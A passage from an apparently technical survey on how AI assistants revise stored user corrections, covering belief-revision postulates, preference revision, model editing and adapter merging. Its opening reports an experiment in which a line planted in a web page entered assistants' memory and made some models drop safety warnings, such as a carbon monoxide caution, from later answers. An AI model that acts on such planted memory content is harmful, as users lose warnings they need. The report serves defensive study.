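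The planted line changed later answers to unrelated questions. Gemini left out at least one critical point in 93 per cent of them and DeepSeek in 84 per cent, compared with 21 and 7 per cent when the same page didn't contain the line. In one case, the memory recorded that the user had an attached garage. Asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, Gemini answered "Under an eave or awning." The answer without the planted line had begun by warning against running the generator in the garage. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the planted line, and GPT-6 Luna's answers didn't change.

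Credibility-limited revision could reject such a line if the memory recorded its source. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, has a similar rule that models should treat instructions inside a document as information to consider, not as commands. It also calls for more caution about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about those that make the model more conservative. A request for brevity is hard to classify this way because it looks harmless but can lead the model to omit a warning about carbon monoxide.

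Genuine preferences caused the same problem on a smaller scale. When the memory recorded that the user "prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers missing a critical point rose from 16 to 64 per cent for Gemini, from 7 to 23 per cent for DeepSeek and from 4 to 14 per cent for Haiku. Between 78 and 96 per cent of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. After a chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers, models usually recorded this as a general trait, and four of the five then omitted critical points more often than with a neutral memory, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Much of that rise may come from having had an earlier chat at all, since only DeepSeek showed a clear increase over the same chat without the remark.

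The stated preference is the hardest case for Success because the user did say it, nobody tampered with it, and nothing later contradicted it, yet it was never about generators. Cahyono had models first list what the user had to know, without seeing the stored preferences, and only then shorten the answer. Four of the five models restored more of the missing content this way than with a one-line instruction never to omit such things. The instruction mostly made them disclose the omission.

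### Asking the user

An assistant that can't tell a slip from a change of mind, or a new rule from an exception, can ask the user. OpenAI tells its models to lean towards asking for confirmation before a high-stakes action if the user may have made a mistake or it is unclear where an instruction came from. When less is at stake, a model may make a safe guess and state its assumptions.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of when a question is worth the interruption. Suppose the assistant's best guess has a probability p of being wrong, a wrong guess costs the user L, and answering a question costs c. If the user's reply settles the matter, the assistant should ask whenever

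p × L > c.

People's preferences shifted after 17.5 per cent of experiences, and that figure can stand in for p. The assistant should then ask if the harm to the user from acting on an outdated preference would be more than about six times the bother of answering the question. This rule would rarely justify a question about the tone of an email, but it could easily justify one about a report that is about to go to the board.

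The experiments give only indirect evidence that asking would work. The sentence that Li and colleagues added to the history is much like a user's reply to a question. It produced the largest improvement they reported for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but the models still scored only about 49 and 69 per cent, so an assistant can get a clear answer to its question and still respond wrongly. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another if not. That makes sense in a test of judgement, but such an answer is often a reasonable substitute for a question. None of these studies let a model ask the user a question and then measured whether the reply was worth the interruption.

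The wording of the question also matters. The answer to "Should I drop the page limit?" settles the limit for this board report but not for next week's. "Should board reports always be allowed to run over a page?" is just as easy for the user to answer, and a yes gives the assistant the exception ¬d → b, which it could not have worked out from the corrections alone.

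## What counts as the smallest change?

After accepting a correction, an assistant still has to decide what else to change. Nearly every approach is meant to change as little as possible, but each measures change differently. Dalal's method counts the propositional variables whose truth values change. Natural revision moves as few possible worlds as it can within the plausibility ranking. If beliefs are stored as a list, designers can count deleted entries. For preferences, they can count reversed comparisons, and for fine-tuning, they can measure how far the weights have moved.

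These measures give different results even in small cases. In the board report, giving up either the page limit or the figures rule deletes one entry, so counting entries gives a tie, but counting letters favours the page limit. Almeida and Casals argue more generally that an agent's explicit beliefs and those it has only derived may call for different standards of minimal change, which can lead to different revisions.

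### Keeping unrelated corrections

As full meet revision shows, an agent can satisfy the AGM postulates and still discard all its old beliefs whenever there is a conflict. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, calls this operator the trivial update and rules it out by dividing beliefs by subject. Suppose the letters of the language fall into two groups, and K contains exactly what follows from two sentences: x, which uses only letters from the first group, and y, which uses only letters from the second. If the new sentence p uses only letters from the first group, Parikh's axiom P requires that

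K * p = (Cn(x) *′ p) + y,

where *′ is revision within the first group's language. Whatever happens to x, the agent keeps y. If you believe only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and you then meet Susan and find that she isn't, you should still believe that Barbara is rich. If you had also believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, the two subjects would be connected and the axiom would not protect your belief about Barbara.

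Parikh proved that every belief set has a single finest division into separate subjects. He also constructed an operator that satisfies axiom P and the six basic AGM postulates. When there is a conflict, the operator finds the subjects that the new sentence involves, applies the trivial update to those and leaves the rest alone. This preserves unrelated corrections, such as a request for British spelling, and reduces the computation needed for revision because the agent can ignore most of its beliefs. Kourousias and Makinson later showed in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance* how to modify AGM operations so that they always meet Parikh's condition. Even when the condition is met, an agent can lose everything it believed about the subject being revised.

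Axiom P gives the wrong answer in the board report example. Before the user mentions the board, the assistant's belief set is equivalent to b ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬f, meaning the report fits on one page, is not for the board and leaves out some figures. Each part uses a different letter, so the finest division treats them as three separate subjects. The user's message, d, concerns only one of them. Axiom P therefore requires the assistant to keep b and ¬f and write a one-page board report with figures missing, as Dalal's method does. The figures rule, d → f, connects the board with the figures, but it follows from ¬d, so the connection is lost once the assistant believes ¬d and the rule adds nothing to the belief set.

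Dividing the list of corrections instead of the belief set avoids this. The page limit, the figures rule and the fixed fact about page sizes share letters, so they belong to one subject, and British spelling belongs to another. The spelling rule is then safe, and the assistant can still choose between the other two corrections.

The division also depends on the vocabulary. In another of Parikh's examples, a parent believes that two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to the cinema together and are not home yet. Then Uma turns up at home. If the parent's basic sentences are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", axiom P keeps the belief that Vikram is out. If the basic sentences are "either both are home or neither is" and "Uma is home", axiom P keeps the belief that both or neither are home, so the parent concludes that Vikram is home too. Both vocabularies can express the same things. Similarly,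 whether changing an answer's length should also change its use of tables depends on which basic term the assistant has, "uses tables" or "uses tables if and only if it is brief".

Axiom P, the exact form of the relevance principle, conflicts with the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2020), in *Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*, showed that this conflict arises in a language of any finite size. An earlier proof had covered only one case with three letters. They also showed that axiom P is inconsistent with Independence and with Spohn's rule for shifting ranks. A designer therefore has to choose between protecting unrelated beliefs and protecting the ranking.

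### Corrections as changes to a preference order

Many corrections are comparisons, such as "I'd rather have a chart than a table." The smallest change is then the one that keeps as much as possible of the user's earlier preference order. Sven Ove Hansson connected preference change with belief revision in *Changes in Preference* (1995). *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2022) developed the idea with postulates modelled on AGM.

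In their example, a streaming service believes that a user prefers an arthouse film (a) to a biopic (b), and the biopic to a comedy (c). The user then says the comedy is better than the arthouse film. The service now has three comparisons: a over b, b over c, and c over a. Any two are compatible, but all three together form a cycle. As in the board report, checking the new correction against each old one separately would reveal no conflict.

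Haret and Wallner replace possible worlds with complete orders of the options. A preference statement is a list of comparisons, and it allows every order that contains all of them. Their six postulates then closely follow the AGM ones. The result must satisfy the new statement, for example, and if the old and new statements are compatible, the agent simply combines them. An operator satisfies the six postulates exactly when, for each old statement, there is a ranking of all complete orders such that:

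- the orders that the old statement allows are tied for first place;
- equivalent old statements have the same ranking;
- revision selects the highest-ranked orders that the new statement allows.

One way to rank the orders is by Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two orders arrange differently. Three orders put c above a:

| New order | Pairs reversed from a, b, c | Distance |
|---|---|---|
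| c, a, b | a and c, b and c | 2 |
| b, c, a | a and b, a and c | 2 |
| c, b, a | All three | 3 |

The orders c, a, b and b, c, a therefore tie for the smallest change. No single preference statement allows exactly these two orders. The only comparison they share is c over a, and a statement containing just that comparison also allows c, b, a, which is further away. The service can store the two orders as alternatives, but the operator takes a single statement as input, so the service can't apply it directly to the pair when the next correction arrives.

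Other reasonable distances have the same problem. Haret and Wallner proved this for every distance that is symmetric, does not depend on the options' names, ignores any beginning or ending that the orders share, and agrees with Kendall tau whenever Kendall tau puts one order nearer than another. An exception is possible if the distance may treat orders at different Kendall tau distances as equally far away. Treating all other orders as equally distant always gives a single statement, but it keeps only "c over a", which is the trivial update again. With three options, this is the only distance-based method that works, and Haret and Wallner conjecture that this holds for any number of options.

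Their second model breaks the tie by ranking the comparisons between neighbours in the old order. If ranking a over b matters more to the user than ranking b over c, the service keeps the first comparison, and the new order is c, a, b. With the opposite priority, the new order is b, c, a. In an earlier version, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), Haret and Wallner also allow the two comparisons to be equally important. The service then gives up both and keeps only c over a, so the biopic's position is undetermined.

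In a longer list, the procedure starts with the new comparisons and every old one that is not part of a cycle. It then goes through the neighbouring pairs from most to least important, restoring each one that doesn't create a cycle. Suppose the old order is a, b, c, d, the user puts c above a, and keeping a above b matters more than keeping b above c. The procedure keeps a, b and c above d, restores a above b, and rejects b above c. The new order is c, a, b, d.

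Haret and Wallner's main theorem is that this procedure characterises the operators that satisfy four further postulates, one of which forbids comparisons that come from neither the old order nor the new statement. The theorem does not account for some messages that reverse two comparisons at once. If the user puts c above a and d above b, and a over b matters most, the procedure restores a over b and c over d but rejects b over c. It then stops without ranking a against d, although the old order had a above d and that comparison still fits. A designer could fix this by restoring any old comparison that still fits. The service would still have to find out which comparisons matter most to the user.

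### What people change

All these methods assume that smaller changes are better, but people often change more than consistency requires. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 60 participants each. Each problem contained one or two everyday rules (such as "people who are worried find it difficult to concentrate"), a fact about a particular case, and new information that contradicted what the rules and fact implied.

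In the first experiment, participants explained the contradiction in their own words. Of the explanations that could be classified, 83 per cent implied that a rule was wrong or had exceptions, and 17 per cent that the fact was wrong. For example, a participant might suggest that worried people with good coping strategies can still concentrate. In the second experiment, participants received such an explanation from a source described as trustworthy and chose which statements to keep, discard or alter. Of their revisions, 86 per cent changed a rule or more than two statements.

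Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions non-minimal because a general rule contains more information than a single fact. But discarding either one restores consistency, and contraction on a list of beliefs allows both choices. The first two experiments therefore mostly show which kind of belief people prefer to give up.

The third experiment is better evidence that people change too much by the usual standard. It replaced each general rule with four specific instances, so that participants could change one and leave the others alone:

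| Problem | Changes needed | Average changes made | Revisions larger than needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two rules, one in conflict | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two rules, both in conflict | At most 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

*Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024) describes similar experiments, in which people also made more than one change on average.

Participants in the third experiment had good reason to make extra changes, because they had also received an explanation. Someone who learns that coping strategies help people concentrate should probably qualify every instance of the rule. Counting changed sentences also treats adding an exception as equal to deleting a statement, although an exception preserves much more. The result is a stronger argument against this measure than against keeping whatever the new information leaves intact.

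Users also give reasons for their corrections. If a user lifts the page limit because "the board wants to see everything," that reason also bears on a rule that puts detailed tables in a separate file. If the assistant changes only the page limit, the user will have to correct it again. Still, these experiments were about everyday facts, and an assistant that extends a user's reason too far may override instructions the user wanted to keep.

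### When small changes prevent learning

Aravanis summarises several results showing that an agent that changes its beliefs too little may never find out the truth. Kelly showed that strict forms of minimal change can severely limit what an agent can learn, an effect called "inductive amnesia". Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets compared revision operators as learning methods. They call a method universal if, with a suitable initial ranking, it eventually reaches the truth in every problem that some method can solve. Lexicographic revision is universal under suitable assumptions, but natural revision, which changes the ranking least, is not universal.

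A small example shows how natural revision fails. Suppose a user wants brief answers, tables or both, and mentions only features that they want. This user wants both. The assistant starts by assuming that the user wants only one of the two, with no opinion about which, and the user alternates between the two requests. As before, b means brief and t means with tables:

| Message | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
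|---|---|---|
| None yet | b¬t = ¬bt > bt | b¬t = ¬bt > bt |
| "Use tables" | ¬bt > b¬t > bt | ¬bt > bt > b¬t |
| "Be brief" | b¬t > ¬bt > bt | bt > b¬t > ¬bt |
| "Use tables" | ¬bt > b¬t > bt | bt > ¬bt > b¬t |

Lexicographic revision reaches the right answer after two messages and stays there. Under natural revision, the assistant switches between long answers with tables and brief answers without them as long as the user keeps repeating the requests. Both messages are true and together settle the question, but the assistant never believes both at once. Restrained revision fails in the same way.

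A different initial ranking doesn't help. If the assistant started by assuming that the user wanted both, it would be right about this user but wrong about one who wanted only tables. That user would keep saying "Use tables", which never contradicts the assumption. For natural revision to learn what such users want, the initial ranking has to put "only tables" above "both" and, for the same reason, "only brevity" above "both", which is enough to cause the endless switching.

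Aravanis also reports a more favourable result by Baccini and colleagues, who found that natural revision is universal for problems in which the agent can eventually be certain of the answer, and for finite problems in which it can observe the negation of anything it can observe. In the example, this would mean users who don't want tables say so. The assistant could then safely start by assuming the user wants both and wait to be corrected.

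These results assume that the messages are true and that the user's wishes stay the same. They show that changing the ranking as little as possible has a drawback even when the user makes no mistakes. They don't show that lexicographic revision is the best choice for users who misspeak or change their minds.

### Editing one fact in a model

The question takes another form when corrections are stored in a model's weights. Model editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, ideally without changing unrelated answers. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is belief revision and has the same difficulties. Several of the 12 open problems they list are about what else an edit should change.

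An edit may be compatible with many possible worlds. If a model is taught that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian or both something else. Edits also usually arrive without a source or any surrounding conversation to help the model choose between these possibilities. Training a model to predict text doesn't obviously give it practice in revising beliefs, so there is little reason to expect that a few more training steps on one sentence will make it work out the consequences. It also isn't clear that a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise, since it may instead imitate different speakers in different contexts.

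To measure what editing misses, Hase and colleagues generated sentences from about 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. For example, where someone studied affected their probable occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. For each edit, the Bayesian model treated the new fact as strong evidence, in some cases equivalent to 1,000 observations, and calculated how probable every related fact should become. These probabilities gave the researchers an exact standard for judging the edited language model.

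They made each edit with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible. When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the language model agreed with the Bayesian model this often:

| Question | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| The related fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91 | 90 |
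| The related kind of fact about another subject | 98 | 98 |

In one case, they changed where a person had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not infer the new occupation. It also did not accept the same sentence about her university with "is true" added at the end.

These edits hardly changed the model's answers about other people, so they were nearly perfect by the usual measure of side effects. The model failed by changing too little. An AGM agent would at least accept whatever followed logically from the new sentence. Hase and colleagues note that their model was small and lacked some basic logical abilities, so a larger one might do better. But earlier studies of ordinary pretrained models also found that edits often fail to carry over to related facts. The size of an edit may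 not help in judging it either, since size hardly predicted which facts survived in later merging experiments by Rahamim and colleagues.

### Why small weight changes can have large effects

The simplest adapter shows why size is a poor guide to behaviour. A rank-1 adapter changes a weight matrix by ΔW = uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. If the layer receives the input x, its output changes by

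ΔW x = (v · x)u.

The size of the weight change depends only on the lengths of u and v, but its effect also depends on v · x, which measures how far the input points in the direction of v. If v points in a direction that only questions about board reports share, the adapter affects only those questions. If v points in a direction common to all inputs, an adapter of the same size changes the output for every question.

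A small change in a layer's output can alter an answer completely. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 50.1 per cent and "no" 49.9 per cent, a slight shift reverses which answer is more likely, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ too. If "yes" has a probability of 99 per cent, a much larger shift may make no visible difference. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, can change the weights a lot but leaves every answer the same.

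A designer who wants a correction to have few side effects therefore has to compare the model's answers before and after training. The choice of questions affects the result, much as the choice of letters did for Parikh. The edits by Hase and colleagues would have scored almost perfectly on questions about other people.

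## Does order matter, and can a correction be withdrawn?

In AGM revision, order matters only when corrections conflict. "Use tables" and "Use British spelling" lead to the same beliefs in either order, while "Use tables" and "No tables" lead to opposite beliefs depending on which comes first. Users probably expect an assistant to work this way. Methods that store corrections in weights can fail to do so. Some ignore order even when corrections conflict, and others let it affect unrelated corrections.

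### The postulates applied to weights

The postulates are about sets of sentences, so applying them to weights takes some translation. One can test whether a model's answers satisfy a postulate, or work out from the formulas what a method guarantees. The two approaches can give different results, because models with different weights sometimes give the same answers. In the table, "derived" means that a point follows from how training and adding task vectors work, and "measured" means that researchers have observed it in a model's answers.

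| Postulate | What happens when corrections are in the weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | A model can learn a fact without what follows from it | Measured |
| Success | A plain sum cannot always follow the newest correction | Derived |
| Inclusion | A vector can bring in habits that nobody asked for | Measured |
| Vacuity | A request that the model already follows still changes the weights | Derived |
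| Consistency | No clear counterpart, since any weights produce some answer | None |
| Extensionality | Two wordings of one request train different vectors | Derived |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Training on two requests together differs from adding their vectors | Derived and measured |
| C2 | A correction keeps its effect after a later one contradicts it | Derived |
| Recovery | Subtracting a vector and adding it back restores the weights | Derived |

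Addition gives the same total in any order, so θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ is the same model whichever vector came last. If τ₁ came from "Use tables in every answer" and τ₂ from "Never use tables", Success requires the model to use tables when τ₁ came last and to avoid them when τ₂ did. The same model can't do both, so it violates Success in at least one order.

A designer can favour the newest correction by giving it a larger coefficient. For example, the system could halve the accumulated change at each step and add half of the new vector. The newest correction then has a coefficient of 1/2, which may still be too small to change the model's answers. After ten more corrections, its coefficient falls to 1/2,048, even if those ten were all about spelling and none contradicted it.

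Vacuity and Inclusion together imply that an agent with consistent beliefs changes nothing when it accepts something it already believes. A plain sum breaks this rule, since it counts a repeated request twice. Training each vector from the current model instead of the original one would reduce the problem, because the current model already fits the new examples fairly well. But this wouldn't eliminate the problem, since the usual training loss reaches zero only when the model gives the desired answer a probability of exactly 1.

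Extensionality fails because "at most one page" and "no longer than one page" contain different words, which produce different gradients. The two resulting models may still write equally short reports, so only a test can show whether the difference matters.

Under C2, "Use tables" followed by "No tables" should have the same result as "No tables" alone. For a plain sum, this requires θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ = θ₀ + τ₂, which holds only if τ₁ is zero. Even exactly opposite vectors would violate C2, because they would cancel and restore the original model, including any tendency to use or avoid tables. Similarly, under an improvement operator, the first "Not brief" only cancels "Be brief".

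### Merging all at once or one at a time

A method can treat its inputs alike and still depend on order if it merges them in several steps. Suppose three corrections would change one weight by 0.8, −0.6 and −0.9. Without trimming, TIES averages the changes that share the sign of their total, which gives:

| How the system merges them | Change to the weight |
|---|---|
| All three together | −0.75 |
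| 0.8, then −0.6, then −0.9 | −0.9 |
| −0.6, then −0.9, then 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last value wins in both sequences, but only because it is large enough. In the first sequence, −0.6 lost to 0.8 even though −0.6 was the newest value at that point. The results differ because a merged value doesn't record how many corrections went into it.

Xia (2026), in *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging*, measured how much this can matter in practice. For each weight matrix, Xia's method finds the r input directions in which each task's update acts most strongly. It then removes from every update whatever lies in the other tasks' directions, and adds up what is left:

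θ(merged) = θ₀ + Σ Δᵢ(I − Pᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is the update for task i, I is the identity matrix, and Pᵢ picks out the part of Δᵢ that lies in the strongest directions of all the other tasks. Since each update is compared with all the others, the order of the tasks makes no difference. With r = 16, the method merged eight image classifiers into one model with an average accuracy of 89.45 per cent, against 77.57 for TIES and 75.23 for task arithmetic.

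Xia also tried merging one task at a time, removing from each new update only the directions of the tasks already merged. With r = 8, this scored 69.64 per cent, while merging all eight together scored 88.03. The loss fell mainly on the later tasks:

| Task | Position | One at a time, r = 8 (%) | All together, r = 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Early | 99.59 | 99.07 |
| Satellite images | Early | 93.81 | 98.44 |
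| Aerial scenes | Late | 64.78 | 93.22 |
| Car models | Late | 51.14 | 84.25 |
| Everyday scenes | Late | 36.14 | 74.97 |

The two columns use different values of r, but that changes the joint method's average by only 1.4 points. The late tasks are also harder on the whole, but difficulty alone can't explain why the three late tasks lost 28 to 39 points while the two early ones lost at most 5. Running the tasks in reverse order would be a better check.

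Xia attributes the loss to an asymmetry. Merging removes everything in a new update that overlaps with earlier ones, but it leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Their effects in the new task's directions stay in the sum and distort it. The amount removed is not the cause, because merging updates one at a time kept slightly more of their combined size (35.9 per cent, against 33.4).

This is the reverse of Success. An assistant that merged its corrections this way would keep the page limit because it came first, and would follow the figures rule less well because it came later. It would also follow later corrections less well when they are compatible with everything before them, as Xia's eight tasks are.

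Joint merging has a different problem with repetition. It follows from the formula, but Xia's experiments don't test it. Suppose a user makes the same request twice and the assistant trains two identical adapters of rank 8. With r = 16, each adapter's strongest directions include every direction in which the other acts. The method therefore removes both adapters completely, so repeating the request leaves the merged model without the requested change.

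The method also fails on language tasks. When Xia merged eight RoBERTa models, each trained on a different language task, joint projection scored 31.43, while task arithmetic scored 59.70 with a coefficient of 0.2 and 39.76 with a coefficient of 1. The order effects in the image experiments may therefore not be the same size in an assistant.

*Merge before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025) uses two measures to distinguish ways that learning in sequence can go wrong. Forgetting is how much worse a model does on an old task than it did just after learning it. Intransigence is how far the model falls short, just after learning a new task, of the best it could have done. Intransigence corresponds to a failure of Success, and forgetting corresponds to losing old corrections, which the new one may not contradict. The paper also shows, by treating fine-tuning as approximately linear, that forgetting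 is at most a constant times the distance the adapter has moved since it learned the old task, though this bound doesn't predict how much the model will forget.

### Long sequences of edits

Model editing tends towards forgetting. Each edit changes the weights that the last one left, and most methods do little to protect earlier edits. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, made 8,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time and scored the earliest ones separately. The table averages accuracy on the edited questions and on reworded versions of them:

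| Method | All edits (%) | Earliest edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 36.2 | 38.3 |
| ROME | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.4 | 9.1 |
| RLEdit | 80.5 | 70.7 |
| HiEdit | 81.0 | 75.2 |

After editing with ROME or AlphaEdit, the model gave fewer of the intended answers than before any editing. RLEdit and HiEdit worked much better, but their earliest edits still did worse than average.

HiEdit uses two small networks. One chooses which layers to change for each fact and the other calculates the change, so each edit alters only half of the layers it could. In Llama, the gap between all edits and the earliest ones was 5.9 points with HiEdit, compared with 9.7 with RLEdit. In Gemma 2 9B, HiEdit's gap was slightly wider than RLEdit's (11.5 points against 9.8), but it kept more of the earliest edits (68.7 per cent against 57.7).

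Scores also depend heavily on how answers are marked. The usual method for CounterFact, a set of false statements that researchers teach to models, ignores part of a long answer. When Wang and colleagues required the whole answer to be right, HiEdit's score on the edited questions fell from 66.5 to 31.7 per cent and AlphaEdit's from 73.1 to 11.6 per cent. On reworded questions, HiEdit scored 22.4 per cent. The model often gave the new answer to one wording but not to another with the same meaning, which violates Closure.

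Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that the editors that survive long sequences share a step, which they call lifelong normalization. The editor keeps a running mean m and standard deviation s of the gradients from all edits so far, and rescales each new gradient v before using it:

(v − m)/s

Ma and colleagues built an editor called StableEdit around this normalization step. After 20,000 edits with StableEdit, Mistral 7B scored 78.9 per cent on the edited facts. Without normalization, it scored 39.1 per cent, the same as the unedited model.

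They also found that early edits can help later ones. Editors with normalization did better on the second half of a sequence if they had also made the first half. The benefit seems to come from better estimates of the mean and spread used for normalization, not from the facts in the early edits. StableEdit scored 87.6 per cent on a sequence of general questions after warming up on medical facts, about the same as after warming up on questions of the same kind (87.4).

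Order also matters because the running estimates, m and s, change over the sequence. The same edit therefore changes the weights differently at the start than at the end.

Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the changes stay limited in size and the changes for unrelated edits become nearly orthogonal, so those edits interfere less with each other. The theorem doesn't cover two corrections about the length of the same report, because they are closely related. These corrections should interfere if the new one is meant to replace the old one, but nothing in the method ensures that the newer one prevails.

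On a set of facts drawn from changes to Wikidata, StableEdit scored 81.2 per cent after 17,000 edits to a version of Llama 3 8B and 72.4 per cent after 500,000. UltraEdit, the method it builds on, scored 79.6 and 69.0 per cent. Ma and colleagues made the edits in batches of 100, so their 500,000 edits amount to 5,000 changes to the weights, fewer than the 8,000 that Wang and colleagues made.

AlphaEdit seems to work much better when edits are made in large batches. It scored 86.1 per cent after 20,000 edits in 200 batches, but only 16.2 per cent after 8,000 single edits to a similar Llama model on facts from the same collection. The two studies' set-ups may differ in other ways. Users make corrections a few at a time, so the single-edit result is the better guide to how the method would perform in an assistant.

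These experiments mostly edit separate facts, so the later edits rarely conflicted with the earlier ones, and Vacuity would have required the model to keep them all. The loss of early edits can still look like Success, because the model retains the newest edits best.

### Subtracting a stored correction

If an assistant adds task vectors and stores each vector τ with its coefficient λ, it can withdraw a correction by subtracting λτ. Apart from rounding, the weights are then what they would have been if the user had never made the correction. Sun and colleagues had poor results when they subtracted personality vectors, but they subtracted them from a model that did not already have those vectors added.

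Subtracting a correction's vector restores the assistant's old behaviour, which AGM contraction cannot do. Suppose an assistant believes that the user wants no tables, accepts "Use tables", and then contracts by it. It ends up with no opinion about tables, because the revision deleted the old belief and the contraction doesn't bring it back. A user who says "Ignore my last message" wants the old behaviour back. The Recovery postulate guarantees restoration only in the opposite sequence, when the agent gives up a belief and then accepts it again. Subtracting a vector and then adding it back also restores the weights.

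The method requires that the assistant trained each vector separately from the original model. If it trained the second correction on top of the first, the second vector depends on the first, and subtracting the first leaves a combination that no training produced.

Trimming and sign selection also prevent exact withdrawal. In the earlier example with three weights, τ₁ was (0.8, 0.4, 0), τ₂ was (−0.6, 0.5, 0.2), and TIES without trimming merged them into (0.8, 0.45, 0.2). Withdrawing τ₂ should leave τ₁, but subtracting τ₂ from the merged vector gives (1.4, −0.05, 0). TIES had already discarded the −0.6 at the first weight, so subtracting it wrongly raises that weight from 0.8 to 1.4.

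A better formula can't always solve this. If τ₂ had changed the first weight by −0.1 instead of −0.6, TIES would still have produced 0.8. An assistant that later withdraws τ₁ therefore can't determine from the merged weights which change to restore. It has to keep τ₂ as well and merge again without τ₁.

The same is true of joint null-space projection, because the part of each update that the method keeps depends on all the others. However, repeating the merge takes little compute. Xia's merge of eight image models took about 61 seconds on an ordinary processor.

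Storing the adapters is also practical, at least for one user. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, forty adapters of rank 8 contain about 2.6 million numbers, less than a sixth as many as the matrix. Qiao and Mahdavi instead merge each new adapter into a single running one and discard the old ones. This keeps memory use constant however many tasks arrive, but the assistant can no longer withdraw a correction by subtracting its adapter.

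An assistant that must let users withdraw corrections should therefore treat its separate adapters as a belief base and the merged model as derived from them. To withdraw a correction, it deletes the adapter for that correction and merges the rest again.

### Reversing an edit without a record

Sometimes nobody has kept the vectors. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove chosen edits using only the edited model, without the original model or a list of the other edits. They assumed another method had already identified which facts to reverse.

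Earlier work had found that edits mostly affect the strongest components in the singular value decomposition of an edited matrix. Deleting those components removes nearly all the edits at once. Jiang and colleagues use the model with these components deleted as a rough guide to how the original would have answered. They then:

1. multiply every entry in the strongest components by an adjustable gate between 0 and 1;
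2. train the gates so that the model's predictions on the chosen facts approach the guide's;
3. penalise changes in how the layer processes words other than the end of the subject's name, where the editing methods store facts;
4. rescale the components to their original length, which helps to preserve the other edits.

For the main tests, they made 100 edits and reversed either one or fifty of them. They compared their method with re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to teach the model the guide's answers. A reversal succeeds if the model's next token (a word or part of one) matches the original model's. Another edit survives if the next token stays the same as before the reversal. For Llama 3 8B with an editing method called SimIE, the results were:

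| Facts and method | One edit: reversed (%) | One edit: others kept (%) | Fifty edits: reversed (%) | Fifty edits: others kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, gates | 69 | 92.7 | 74 | 80 |
| CounterFact, re-editing | 72 | 98.9 | 74 | 91 |
| ZsRE, gates | 68 | 89.3 | 67 | 85 |
| ZsRE, re-editing | 77 | 99.1 | 76 | 61 |

Before any reversal, the edited model already matched the original on 30 per cent of the CounterFact questions and 13 per cent of those from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. The gates remove much of an edit's effect, but they also do a lot of damage to other facts. Reversing a single ZsRE edit with the gates changed the model's next token for about 11 of the other 99 facts on average, while re-editing changed about one. The gates have an advantage when many ZsRE edits must be reversed at once, because re-editing then damages more of the other facts.

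Results varied widely between models and editing methods. When ROME, which changes one layer, made fifty ZsRE edits to Mistral 7B, the gates reversed 95 per cent of the edits they were meant to reverse and kept 93 per cent of the others. When MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, was used on Llama, the gates reversed only 47 per cent and kept 49 per cent. Reversal had little effect on the MEMIT-edited Llama model's general language ability, as measured by its scores on six standard tasks.

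Rewording also caused trouble here, because the reversal carried over to differently worded prompts but not completely. Jiang and colleagues trained the gates on paraphrases of the original editing prompts. For ROME edits to Llama on ZsRE, the distance from the original model's predictions (where 0 means identical predictions) fell from 6.51 to 0.49 on the paraphrases and from 9.24 to 1.15 on the original prompts.

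Withdrawing a correction from a stored list is far more precise, because every other entry stays unchanged unless it helps imply the withdrawn one.

A list also lets an assistant restore an older correction. If a user asks for two-page reports, then one-page reports, and then withdraws the second request, an assistant that kept both entries returns to two pages. Edit reversal is meant to restore the original model, so the reports would return to whatever length the model used before either request.

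### Training described as belief revision

Weight-based methods break many of the postulates, but Aravanis proved that lexicographic revision and a matching kind of contraction can describe the training of some simple networks with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Each combination of inputs is a possible world, and the network's belief set at any moment is whatever is true in all the worlds for which it outputs yes.

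In one example, Aravanis trained a network to answer yes if at least two of its three inputs were 1. It first answered yes to all eight input combinations, then to seven, then six, and finally the correct four. The first change ruled out only the combination with no 1s, as if the network had accepted the sentence "at least one input is 1".

In general, a training step can add worlds as well as remove them. If Kᵢ is the belief set before the step, the theorem describes the one after it as

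Kᵢ₊₁ = (Kᵢ * φ₁) ÷ φ₂.

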